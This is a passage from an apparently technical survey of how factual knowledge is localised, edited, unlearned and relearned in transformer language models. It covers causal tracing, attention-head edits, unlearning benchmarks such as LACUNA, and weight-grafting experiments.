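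Tracing may also be unreliable for single facts because its result changes with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring localisation and editing, reports three traces for the Eiffel Tower. The strongest effect was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for a prompt ending "in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only three examples, and the prompts ask for slightly different things. But the strongest effect moved by up to eight layers while the weights stayed the same, so it cannot precisely locate the weights that store one fact.

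Researchers still use tracing to justify where they edit. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six model versions and edited the run of neighbouring MLP layers with the largest total effect. It interpreted one concentrated result as a sign of "highly localized factual storage, favorable for precise editing". Average traces are a reasonable rule of thumb for choosing a range of layers, but they do not establish that factual storage is localised or that editing will be precise.

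### Optimised edits at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) is the closest test of the same reasoning for attention heads. It studied truthfulness, not the storage of particular facts, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Earlier work on inference-time intervention had made the model more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 heads, which suggested that those heads encode truthfulness.

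Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then added a fixed vector to the output of each selected head. This vector pointed from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. They measured success by multiplying scores for truthfulness and informativeness, since a model could otherwise do well by refusing to answer.

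With this method, Wang and Veitch found that the selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the standards for ablation tests, this would be good evidence that the selected heads are special.

But the comparison was biased against the random heads, because the probes used to choose heads and the vectors used to change them came from the same activations. In a head where true and false answers produce similar activations, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise, so adding it will do little. Intervening on that head with a better vector might still work well.

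Wang and Veitch therefore trained the interventions to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. At layer $l$, the edit adds

$$(a^l \cdot o^l) \sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $o^l$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of heads to edit, and $W_h$ is head $h$'s output matrix. Training chooses the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edited heads add, and $a^l$, which determines how strongly they add it.

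After this training, the edit to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as a similar edit to all the heads in the model. So did edits to many of the random sets, including sets that had failed with the simpler intervention. The selected heads' earlier advantage came largely from the editing method.

Editing 16 heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing the single head worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. A researcher who tested only one of these five could have concluded that a single head controls truthfulness in Alpaca-7B.

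The edits were somewhat less local than the number of edited heads suggests. Training let each edit write only to the chosen heads, but $a^l$ could read from all 32 heads in the layer. An edit to one head therefore had 128 adjustable numbers for writing and 4,096 for reading, and it could use information about truthfulness that other heads had computed. This may help explain why so many random heads worked. The original inference still fails, because a successful edit to a head does not show that the head contained anything about truthfulness.

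Edits to the selected heads still did slightly better than edits to random ones on one measure, in which the model assigned probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have some special connection to what the model knows, though they do not regard the result as rigorous evidence.

The experiment shows that even a strong edit at a very small site needs to be compared with equally strong edits elsewhere. But truthfulness is a general tendency that affects many answers, while a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location concerns one subject and relation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an optimised edit at a random head could change that fact without changing others.

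### How an edit can succeed where nothing was stored

An extension of Case A, the small network in which an MLP layer stores the tower's location and a head copies it, shows how this happens. The MLP layer writes 3 units of $p$, the direction for Paris, at "Tower". The extension adds a second MLP layer after it, which writes nothing there. The second layer scores zero under both ablation and patching, and its weights contain nothing about the tower.

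Now edit the second layer so that it writes 6 units of $r$, the direction for Rome, whenever its input matches the Eiffel Tower. The vector at "Tower" becomes $3p + 6r$, and the head, with its attention weight of 0.9, copies

$$0.9 \times (3p + 6r) = 2.7\,p + 5.4\,r$$

The Paris-minus-Rome logit falls from 2.7 to −2.7, and the model answers "Rome". The edit also works on paraphrases, because it depends on the building and not the phrasing, and the model still places the Louvre in Paris. The edit therefore passes the usual tests, even though it was made at a layer that had no part in the original fact. The first layer still writes "Paris" as before, but the edit has added a new association that outweighs the old one.

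*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen inside trained MLP layers. Suppose a layer's neuron activations differ between two prompts only along a direction $u$, which the layer's second matrix maps to zero, so the difference has no effect on the output. Another direction $w$ could change the answer, but it is inactive on both prompts. Written as amounts of $u$ and $w$, the activations are $(1, 0)$ for the Colosseum and $(-1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower.

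An experimenter who patches only the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower run adds

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1)$$

and the activation becomes $(0, 1)$. The inactive direction $w$ is now active and changes the answer. It looks as if the experimenter has found where the layer represents the city, but patching the layer's whole activation would have changed nothing.

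Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models. On the name task in GPT-2 small, patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was 13.5%, and patching the entire layer slightly increased the difference. The pattern was similar for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction could change "Paris" to "Rome", but patching the full MLP activation had a negligible effect.

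They also showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction of this kind, so ROME can work by opening a pathway that the model did not use before. They expect such pathways in most MLP layers that lie between two components passing information to each other, and suggest that this explains the results of Hase and colleagues.

If edits work by outweighing the old fact, traces of it should remain in the edited model, and several later studies report that they do. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT write an amplified signal that draws the attention of later layers, while MLP layers continue to encode the original fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied edited models that could still return to their original answers, and found late attention heads carrying information about those answers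 to the last position. Zeroing the heads made the original answer less likely and the new one more likely, but only partly solved the problem. (Retraining an edited model to see how quickly the old fact returns is another way to look for remnants.)

Edited models are also a useful check on head attribution, because the experimenter knows which weights supply the new answer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, applied attribution to models after several kinds of edit and found that attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer. Methods such as ROME change only MLP weights, so high attention scores for the new fact must come from heads responding to the edited layer's output.

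### How much a successful or failed edit proves

How far a successful edit should change anyone's mind depends on how often the same edit succeeds in the wrong place. Suppose that a method succeeds at 99% of layers that store a fact and at 96% of layers that do not, roughly in line with ROME's scores in GPT-J. If a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a layer stores the fact, a successful edit should raise this to

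$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.99}{0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.96} \approx 0.205$$

or 20.5%. If the method succeeded at only 10% of the layers that do not store the fact, the same result would raise the probability to about 71%. A weaker editing method can therefore provide better evidence of storage, as long as it still works where the fact is.

A failed edit is also ambiguous, because an edit can fail even where the fact is stored. Suppose that three MLP layers each write 1 unit of $p$ at "Tower", so that all three store the tower's location. Replacing one layer's entry with an equally strong false one, 1 unit of $r$, leaves $2p + r$. The head then copies $1.8p + 0.9r$, and the model still answers "Paris". In the earlier example, an edit that wrote 6 units of $r$ succeeded at a layer that stored nothing. In both cases, the outcome depends on how strong the edit is compared with everything else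 the model writes about the tower.

An edit can also fail because it changes the wrong matrix, limits weight changes too strictly, or fits the wording of one prompt. All of these could apply to the attention edit at layer 33, which left the heads' output matrices unchanged, limited every weight change to 0.001 and trained on a single statement. It also tested only one late layer, while results on Qwen models suggest that early attention layers may matter too. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) writes new associations into attention output matrices, much as ROME does with MLP layers. But it also edits MLP layers, so its successes cannot be credited to attention alone.

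To interpret a failed attention edit, we need to know how often the method succeeds when attention weights do store the fact. Case B provides a way to test this, because a head's OV map there stores the link between the tower and Paris. If fine-tuning of the kind Meng and colleagues used could not make such a network answer "Rome" across different phrasings, the same method's failure in GPT-2 XL would be weak evidence about where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

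## Unlearning tests that separate extraction heads from lookup layers

An edit can produce the intended answer on one prompt and still leave the old fact in the model. Unlearning researchers therefore need to distinguish a model that no longer contains a fact from one that has only stopped stating it in a particular format. To tell these apart, Guo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, retraining and probes in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They compared training the components that strongly affect the output with training the MLP layers that seem to look facts up.

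### Choosing components by effect or by role

Guo and colleagues call a localisation method "output tracing" if it scores components only by their effect on the answer. They tested two such methods, causal tracing and attribution patching. Their alternative trains only the MLP layers that look up the fact. They used probes to find these layers for facts about athletes' sports. For CounterFact, they used path patching and kept the layers that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

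The sets chosen by output tracing, the lookup layers and a random control set all had the same number of trainable parameters. Two larger baselines trained every MLP layer or the whole model. In each case, gradient descent changed only the chosen weights, to reduce

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is low when the model gives the new, false answer, the second when it still answers questions about other facts correctly, and the third when it predicts ordinary text well. The constants $\lambda$ set the terms' relative weights.

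The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and most results are averages over the three. In one task, the researchers assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. In another, they reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. They also edited 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact, either all at once or in batches of 16.

### Results on questions in a new format

All the methods did about equally well on prompts in the format used for training. They differed when Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about the same facts. For edits to individual athletes, training the lookup layers made the model choose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the other methods did. The advantage was much smaller when the edit changed a whole sport to golf.

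On CounterFact, too, training the lookup layers gave the best multiple-choice results and affected similar subjects less. It also worked best on paraphrases, except when the facts came in batches, where training random components worked better.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to stop associating basketball players with basketball, without teaching the models a replacement sport. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport for these players.

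| Weights trained | Original prompt format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The attribution patching result shows most clearly how a fact can seem to disappear. The model never named basketball in the format it had been trained on, but it chose basketball about three-quarters of the time when given a list of options. Training the random set had hardly any effect, so we can learn little about format from it.

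Training only the lookup layers gave the lowest multiple-choice score, but training the whole model gave one almost as low. Both scores were below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. The advantage over output tracing may therefore come more from not restricting training to poorly chosen components than from finding unusually good ones.

### Why training at the extraction site leaves the fact behind

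Scores based on the output tend to be higher for shared extraction components than for lookups spread across several layers. Case A shows why such scores are a poor guide to removing knowledge. In that case, an MLP layer writes 3 units of the Paris direction $p$ and a head copies them. Suppose the vector at "Tower" also contains 1 unit of $t$, the direction that identifies the building, and a second head reads the same vector to answer multiple-choice questions. Training could change the first head's OV map so that it turns $t$ into 6 units of $r$, the Rome direction. With an attention weight of 0.9, the head then writes $2.7p + 5.4r$, and the model answers "Rome" on the original prompt. The second head still copies $2.7p$, so the model picks "Paris" from a list. If training instead changes the MLP layer's value from $3p$ to $3r$, both heads copy $2.7r$ and the model answers "Rome" in both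 formats.

Training itself seems to favour extraction heads. In a separate experiment on CounterFact, Guo and colleagues had an optimiser choose about six million weights to set to zero. When it could choose from the whole model, it zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10% of those in the lookup layers. When it could choose only from the components selected by attribution patching, the figures were 0.60% and 0.12%. The training loss, like the attribution score, is measured at the output, so both favour components that affect it, and changing a few weights in a shared head can affect many answers at once.

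Causal tracing fits this explanation less well. Within the causal tracing set, the optimiser removed 0.11% of the weights in the extraction heads, slightly less than the 0.13% it removed from the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues also point out that this comparison cannot test their own method. They defined the lookup set as the lookup layers, so the two necessarily overlap completely.

### Reading and relearning the old fact

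Probes can test for the old fact without relying on the model's answers. Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct sport from the model's activations for athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied the probes to the edited athletes. After training guided by output tracing, the probes still recovered the old sport almost perfectly in some early layers. When the researchers trained the lookup layers instead, the probes recovered the old sport least often and the new one earliest.

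This result follows partly from which layers changed. If training does not change the early layers, their activations stay the same, and a probe will read the same sport from them as before. In Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods favoured later MLP layers. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also identified some of the early lookup layers, so the overlap between the methods differed between models.

The low scores after training the lookup layers are more informative, but they do not prove that the old fact is gone. The probes output whichever of three sports has the strongest signal. If an edited layer wrote $3p + 6r$, such a probe would output $r$ even though $3p$ remained.

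Relearning tests address the same question by measuring how easily the old answers return. Guo and colleagues split the athletes targeted by the edit in half, retrained the model on the correct sports for one half and tested it on the other. The retraining data did not include the test athletes, so any correct answers about them had to draw on something that had survived the edit.

Retraining recovered up to 63% of the removed facts after unlearning guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after unlearning that trained the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the 20% suggests that many of the false answers persisted. It does not show that the model had lost all information about these athletes.

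The extended Case A shows how a small change could restore facts that were not in the retraining data. After the edit to the head, the vector at "Tower" still contains $3p$. If retraining on other Paris landmarks makes the head copy $p$ three times as strongly, the head writes $8.1p + 5.4r$ at the end of the tower prompt, and the model answers "Paris" again. After the edit to the MLP layer, the vector contains no $p$ for the head to amplify.

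The relearning test was useful only for the task with individual athletes. When a whole sport had been changed to golf, every approach recovered all the answers, because a model that relearns that half of the players play basketball can infer the rest. On CounterFact, no approach recovered more than 7%, so the test barely distinguished them. Even on individual athletes, Guo and colleagues describe the random and unrestricted baselines as competitive with the lookup layers.

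### What the comparison leaves open

The lookup layers were identified by manual analysis. For facts about athletes' sports, Guo and colleagues also found that some attention heads after layer 2 affected how well a probe could read the sport. Because those heads might have had other roles, such as combining the parts of a name, they trained only MLP layers. The experiment therefore does not rule out that attention weights contribute to the lookup.

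The comparison also provides less evidence about heads than the contrast between extraction and lookup might suggest, because it is mostly between different MLP layers. In the CounterFact analysis, the extraction heads had about 27 million parameters and the extraction MLP layers had 1,028 million, so heads made up only 2.6% of the extraction components' parameters. No experiment trained the extraction heads alone. A version of causal tracing restricted to MLP layers also left facts that the model could relearn easily.

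Another possible explanation for the lookup layers' success is that they come early in the model. An early change can affect everything that later layers do with the subject, whatever the question's format. In Case B, a head stores the association and the MLP layer supplies only the building's identity, but changing that identity would still change the answer in several formats. Random MLP layers control for the type of component but not for its depth. A better control would be equally early MLP layers that do not look up the fact, if researchers could find them.

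Tuning may also have affected the comparison. Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates for causal tracing, the lookup layers and the whole model, then reused those rates for the other approaches. The best rate depended strongly on which components they trained, so the results for attribution patching and the random controls are less certain.

### Fixing the storage site before training

These tests depend on having found the right lookup layers. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance which weights could store a set of facts. They point out that checking a localisation method against another attribution method would show only whether the two agree.

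They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal profiles. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training text about a person in a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update every weight. The eligible weights included attention and MLP matrices in all but the last two layers.

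Boglioni and colleagues then tried to remove the facts of three groups while keeping those of the other three. They measured localisation with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct sites gets a higher score than one from elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{other}})$$

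The score $s$ measures how far, or in what direction, unlearning changed a weight. Random choice gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers tried several scores and reported the highest AUC to avoid penalising a method for one choice of score.

The table shows results for email addresses in the smaller model. Exact memorisation is the share of an answer's tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

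| Unlearning method | Exact memorisation of removed facts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit changes a few MLP matrices, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train, and SimNPO can change weights throughout the model. OracleGrad, a control, is given the locations where the facts are stored and applies a simple unlearning method only there. None of the other three methods did much better than chance at changing the weights that stored the facts.

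Methods did not need to localise the stored information well to perform well on the answers. In the larger model, MemFlex and OracleGrad both reduced exact memorisation of the email addresses to 1.6%, but their localisation AUCs were 0.500 and 0.911, respectively. A reader could not tell from the answers alone that only OracleGrad had found the storage site.

To measure what remained, Boglioni and colleagues retrained each model on other memorised profiles and checked whether the removed information returned. Email addresses returned least after OracleGrad, while large portions of them returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. But SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers and driver's licences, and no phone numbers returned after MemFlex in the larger model.

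SimNPO's good results sometimes came with a large drop in general knowledge scores. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad changed it by less than two. A method can make facts hard to recover by damaging the model more widely, so a relearning test needs a check on unrelated abilities.

*LACUNA* sets an unusually hard localisation problem because the researchers scattered the sites at random, so every eligible matrix contains roughly the same share of them. A method therefore can't raise its score by choosing MLP layers over attention heads, or early layers over late ones. An AUC near 0.5 shows that a method missed the individual weights, but it is not evidence that the method would fail to find lookup layers in a normally trained model.

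OracleGrad also benefits from the construction because the facts to remove and the facts to keep occupy separate weights, so changing one set need not disturb the other. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store facts in such localised weights. Since the restricted training included questions and answers, the chosen weights may also have learned how to extract the profiles, as well as which details belong to whom.

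In preliminary tests, assigning whole attention heads and MLP neurons to each group worked about as well for memorisation as scattering individual weights. A model is therefore fairly flexible about where it can store facts, at least when training forces the location.

### When a correct location is not the best place to train

OracleGrad suggests that knowing the storage site can help, but Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Storage Is Not Strategy* that the storage site may not determine which weights to train. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts by training either part of the original network, which they call the backbone, or a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the network.

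The researchers' storage score identified which set held a fact with an AUC of 0.981. They then tried to remove 36 facts by training either the backbone or an adapter. Both methods used the same loss, data and number of steps, and about six million trainable parameters. They scored each result by forgetting minus damage to other abilities.

Training the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. Training the set that held the fact gave the better result for only 17. A researcher who knew where every fact was stored and always trained there would therefore have made the better choice less than half the time.

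This result reflects the adapter's general advantage more than the effect of storage location. That advantage was large enough to hide any smaller benefit from training where the fact was stored. If half the facts were in each set, as the paired design suggests, always choosing the adapter would match the storage site for 18 facts. The experiment shows that knowing where a fact is stored is not enough to choose an intervention, but it does not show that storage location has no effect.

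It also measured success by the model's answers after training and did not test relearning. An adapter could score well by suppressing a fact that remained in the backbone. The result is therefore compatible with *LACUNA*, where the benefit of the correct site appeared partly in what returned after retraining.

Qian and colleagues found another sign that the best weights to train differ from those that store the facts. On the larger *LACUNA* model, they compared ten ways of choosing MLP weights under two unlearning losses. The Projected Causal method ranked first under one loss and eighth under the other. Both comparisons used the same facts and initial model, so the facts were stored in the same places.

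Storage-based selection did better than random selection on *LACUNA* under both losses, but worse under both on questions derived from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. Qian and colleagues argue that researchers should estimate the effects of a planned update, including possible damage, in addition to localising knowledge. They do not conclude that localisation is uninformative.

### A location can change during training

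Most localisation methods examine the model before training begins. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the components these methods select remain important as the weights change. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, repeatedly measured the causal effects of the connections between weight matrices, and added up how much those effects changed.

Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLP layers, and both changed more on skills than on factual questions. For repeating or reversing sequences, which the researchers classify as skills, attention connections changed by 1.5 to 1.6 on their scale and MLP connections by 0.7 to 0.8. For two sets of factual questions, attention connections changed by 1.1 to 1.2 and MLP connections by 0.4 to 0.5.

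The difference between attention and MLP layers may arise partly because the measure adds up changes over connections, and each layer has many separate attention matrices but only two MLP matrices in this analysis. Both types also changed less on the factual tasks, which this imbalance does not explain. A map made before training therefore seems more likely to stay useful for facts than for skills, although even the factual tasks involved about a third of the attention matrices.

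To see whether the original map helped, Chen and colleagues trained only the components it had selected and compared the results with training the whole model. They also trained random sets of the same size with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices, which controls for component type.

The table compares unlearning biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with unlearning the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. Forgetting is one minus accuracy on the removed task, and retained accuracy is measured on a separate set of science questions.

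| Task and measure | Whole model | Random components | Selected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, forgetting | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.736 |
| Biology, retained accuracy | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.457 |
| Sequence skill, forgetting | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Sequence skill, retained accuracy | 0.324 | 0.359 | 0.367 |

For biology, the selected components did better than random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 points on retained accuracy. For the sequence skill, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. This agrees with the view that localisation works better for knowledge that depends mainly on MLP layers, but the advantage is small even for biology.

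Chen and colleagues are more sceptical and call the success of localisation on knowledge tasks an "illusion of effectiveness". In their view, an old localisation map seems to guide training only because MLP connections change slowly. But a map that stays accurate long enough to guide an update is still useful. The size of the benefit is less convincing. The biology questions have four options, so guessing would give a forgetting score of 0.75, and unlearning with randomly chosen components already came close to that.

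Their results on skills show the problem more clearly. On arithmetic, training the selected components worked much better than training the whole model but no better than training random ones, so much of the benefit came from training fewer weights in the right proportions. Results improved when the researchers selected components from an already fine-tuned model. Because this method requires fine-tuning the model first, it shows what a better forecast of which components to train could achieve, but it doesn't provide that forecast.

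### The right kind of component and the highest score

Hase and colleagues found that the strength of a tracing effect barely predicted where an edit would work, which seems to conflict with these findings. But they edited only MLP layers and tested whether stronger effects identified better layers within that group, whereas Guo and colleagues compared groups of components with different roles. Guo and colleagues also found little difference on the prompts used for training, and the advantage of lookup layers appeared mainly in other formats and after retraining.

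A component's type can matter even if its score does not. Suppose that edits to lookup layers carry over to multiple-choice questions 60% of the time and edits to extraction components 20% of the time. Suppose also that, within each group, edits to high-scoring and low-scoring components carry over equally often. Choosing lookup layers over extraction components then triples the success rate, while choosing by score within either group does not change it. If extraction components have the highest scores overall, choosing the highest-scoring components gives a 20% success rate.

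The random controls in *Navigating by Old Maps* are consistent with this picture, since they had the same mix of attention and MLP matrices as the selected sets and did nearly as well. *LACUNA* tests the opposite case. Its sites are scattered, so the type of component is no guide and only the exact weights matter. Targeting the correct sites gave a clear benefit, but existing methods could not find them.

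The evidence supports using a component's role to narrow down where to train, particularly when the aim is to remove knowledge and not just change the model's answer. It gives little reason to choose the strongest head in an attribution map. A more direct test would compare training only the extraction heads with training equally small sets of weights in the lookup layers. It would use questions in several formats and measure relearning on facts that do not predict one another.

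## Swapping weights between models to find a newly learned fact

Facts that a model learns during fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen texts, are easier to trace than facts from its original training because researchers have the weights from before and after. But a head's output can change while its weights stay the same, so the heads whose attribution scores rose most after fine-tuning still may not be where the new fact is stored.

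### When the output changes and the weights do not

Suppose the MLP layer in Case A has no entry for the Eiffel Tower, and fine-tuning adds one that writes 3 units of $p$, the direction for Paris. The head's direct logit attribution rises from 0 to 2.7, although its weights have not changed. The edited models that Cao and colleagues studied showed the same effect when only MLP weights had changed.

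If the attention weights stay fixed, the change in what a head writes has three parts. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the vectors the head reads before and after fine-tuning, and $W$ and $W'$ its OV map before and after:

$$x'W' - xW = x(W' - W) + (x' - x)W + (x' - x)(W' - W)$$

The term $x(W'-W)$ is the effect of new weights on the old input, and $(x'-x)W$ is the effect of a new input on the old weights. In Case A, the whole change comes from the new input. If a Case B head instead learns the fact by turning the tower's identity $t$ into $p$, the whole change comes from the new weights. The last term, $(x'-x)(W'-W)$, matters when both the input and the weights change. For example, if the MLP layer learns to write a new direction $n$ at "Tower" and the head learns to turn $n$ into $p$, the other two terms are zero and the last term accounts for the whole change.

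Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, defined scores that draw this distinction for any component $C$. With $R$ for the log-probability of the answer's first token, $z$ for the component's input, $y$ for its output and a prime for values from the fine-tuned model, two of the scores are

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R \qquad\quad D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

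The informative score $I_C$ is the gain from giving the old model only one component's new weights. The downstream score $D_C$ is the gain from giving that component its new input while keeping its old weights. A third score, for upstream components, is high if a component's output matters more once later layers have their new weights.

For a newly learned fact, these scores distinguish the two small networks. In Case A the MLP layer is informative and the head is downstream, while in Case B the head is informative and the MLP layer is upstream. The scores would miss the arrangement with $n$, because neither half raises the answer's probability by itself. Feng and colleagues computed the scores from gradients, so the estimates can fail in the same ways as attribution patching.

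Researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo-7B on one fact about each of 20 invented people, such as the city a person lives in, then tested it on something that followed from the fact, such as the language spoken in that city. Informative scores were high for early and middle MLP layers at the tokens of the person's name. Late MLP layers and attention heads at the last token had high downstream scores, so the late heads' contribution to the new facts came in large part from changes in their input.

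But late heads at the last token also had some informative score, and Feng and colleagues conclude that heads can store facts too. The metric allows another explanation. In a second dataset, the model learned which invented person was the mayor of each of 20 cities. A weight change that made all 20 names more likely whenever a question mentioned a mayor would get a positive score, even if it didn't link any name to a city. Scoring the right name relative to the other 19 would prevent this.

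### Putting back the old layers

A more direct test is to fine-tune the whole model and then restore some layers to their old weights. Feng and colleagues did this with the first 24 or the last 8 of the model's 32 layers. In a variant, they froze the same layers during fine-tuning, so the others had to learn the facts. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is best and guessing gives about 9.5.

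| Treatment of the layers | City facts, as trained | City facts, implication | Mayor facts, as trained | Mayor facts, implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First 24 frozen throughout | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 frozen throughout | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
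| No fine-tuning | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Resetting the first 24 layers after fine-tuning badly damaged the model's recall of the city facts, but freezing those layers from the start of fine-tuning did not hurt its performance on the trained statements. The last 8 layers can therefore learn all the city facts when the earlier layers are frozen, although after ordinary fine-tuning they hold only part of what the model needs. Feng and colleagues distinguish where information is stored from where it could be stored. The same distinction applies to successful edits, which may show only where a fact could be stored.

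For the mayor facts, the effect of resetting a block depended on the question. After ordinary fine-tuning, resetting either block barely affected the model's recall of the trained statement, which suggests that the model had stored a copy of these facts in each. But when the question named a landmark instead of its city, resetting the last 8 layers worsened the right mayor's average rank from 1.80 to 6.30, an effect that testing only the trained statement would have missed. To answer this question, the model has to work out the city first, and by then the early layers' copy of the fact seems to be of little use.

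Each block contains both attention and MLP weights, so these experiments do not show which of the two holds the facts.

### Grafting one token at a time

A model uses the same weights at every token, and swapping a whole layer changes what it does at all of them. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Dynamic Weight Grafting* paper, lets the swap differ from token to token. For each component $c$ and token position $t$, the experimenter chooses

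$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $\theta^{\text{pre}}$ are the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ the weights after it, and $\gamma$ a table of zeros and ones. The model processes the prompt one token at a time. Before each token the program inserts the chosen fine-tuned weights, and afterwards it restores the old ones. Later tokens read the keys and values that earlier tokens left in memory, whichever weights produced them.

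Unlike activation patching, a graft leaves the contributions of earlier components in place and changes only the computation that the component performs on them.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1 2B, which have one to three billion parameters. Each dataset contained 1,000 made-up film records, which they turned into nearly 10,000 short texts using ten templates. One dataset paired real actors in invented films, another paired invented actors in invented films, and a third shuffled the casts of real films. The main test used prompts like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and they counted an answer as correct if the co-star's first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They chose this lenient measure partly because models often ranked a word such as "the" higher, or split a name into tokens in several ways.

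In the first test, grafting all the fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last token almost fully restored fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Grafting them everywhere except those two positions restored almost none of it. In this prompt the words in between are "starred in a movie", so new weights acting only on those words cannot supply the co-star.

New weights at either place alone were sometimes enough to produce the new answer. With new weights only at the last token, Gemma reached 53%, compared with 100% after full fine-tuning. The vectors at the actor's name came from weights that had not been trained on the new facts, so in those cases the new weights at the last token must have supplied the co-star. Nief and colleagues call this the recall pathway. With new weights only at the name, GPT-2 XL reached 28%. They call this the enrichment pathway, after the process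 that Geva and colleagues described. Here the components at the last token produced a new answer with their old weights, so comparing head scores before and after fine-tuning would probably credit some heads for a change in their input.

Two things complicate the enrichment result. First, the graft included the fine-tuned embeddings of the name, and Ravfogel and colleagues showed that embeddings can store facts by themselves. Second, grafting by position splits each head's weights, because the model applies a head's value matrix at the token the head reads from but its output matrix at the token it writes to. A graft at the actor's name therefore combines new value matrices with old output matrices, and a graft at the last token does the reverse. Only the graft at both places tests a head's whole new OV map, but it also changes everything else at those positions.

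The strength of each pathway depends on the model and the training. Gemma and Llama had much stronger recall than GPT-2 XL and Pythia. With a lower learning rate and ordinary text mixed into the training data, each pathway was weaker on its own. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each. The two places together again restored nearly full accuracy, and the remaining positions added nothing. Each place alone did worse than it had with the made-up films.

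The last token of the main prompt, "with", is also part of the phrase that expresses the relation, so its importance could come from its position or from the word itself. To separate the two explanations, Nief and colleagues used a question that ended in "An actor named", and the last token mattered about as much as before.

### Attention, MLP layers and the output matrix

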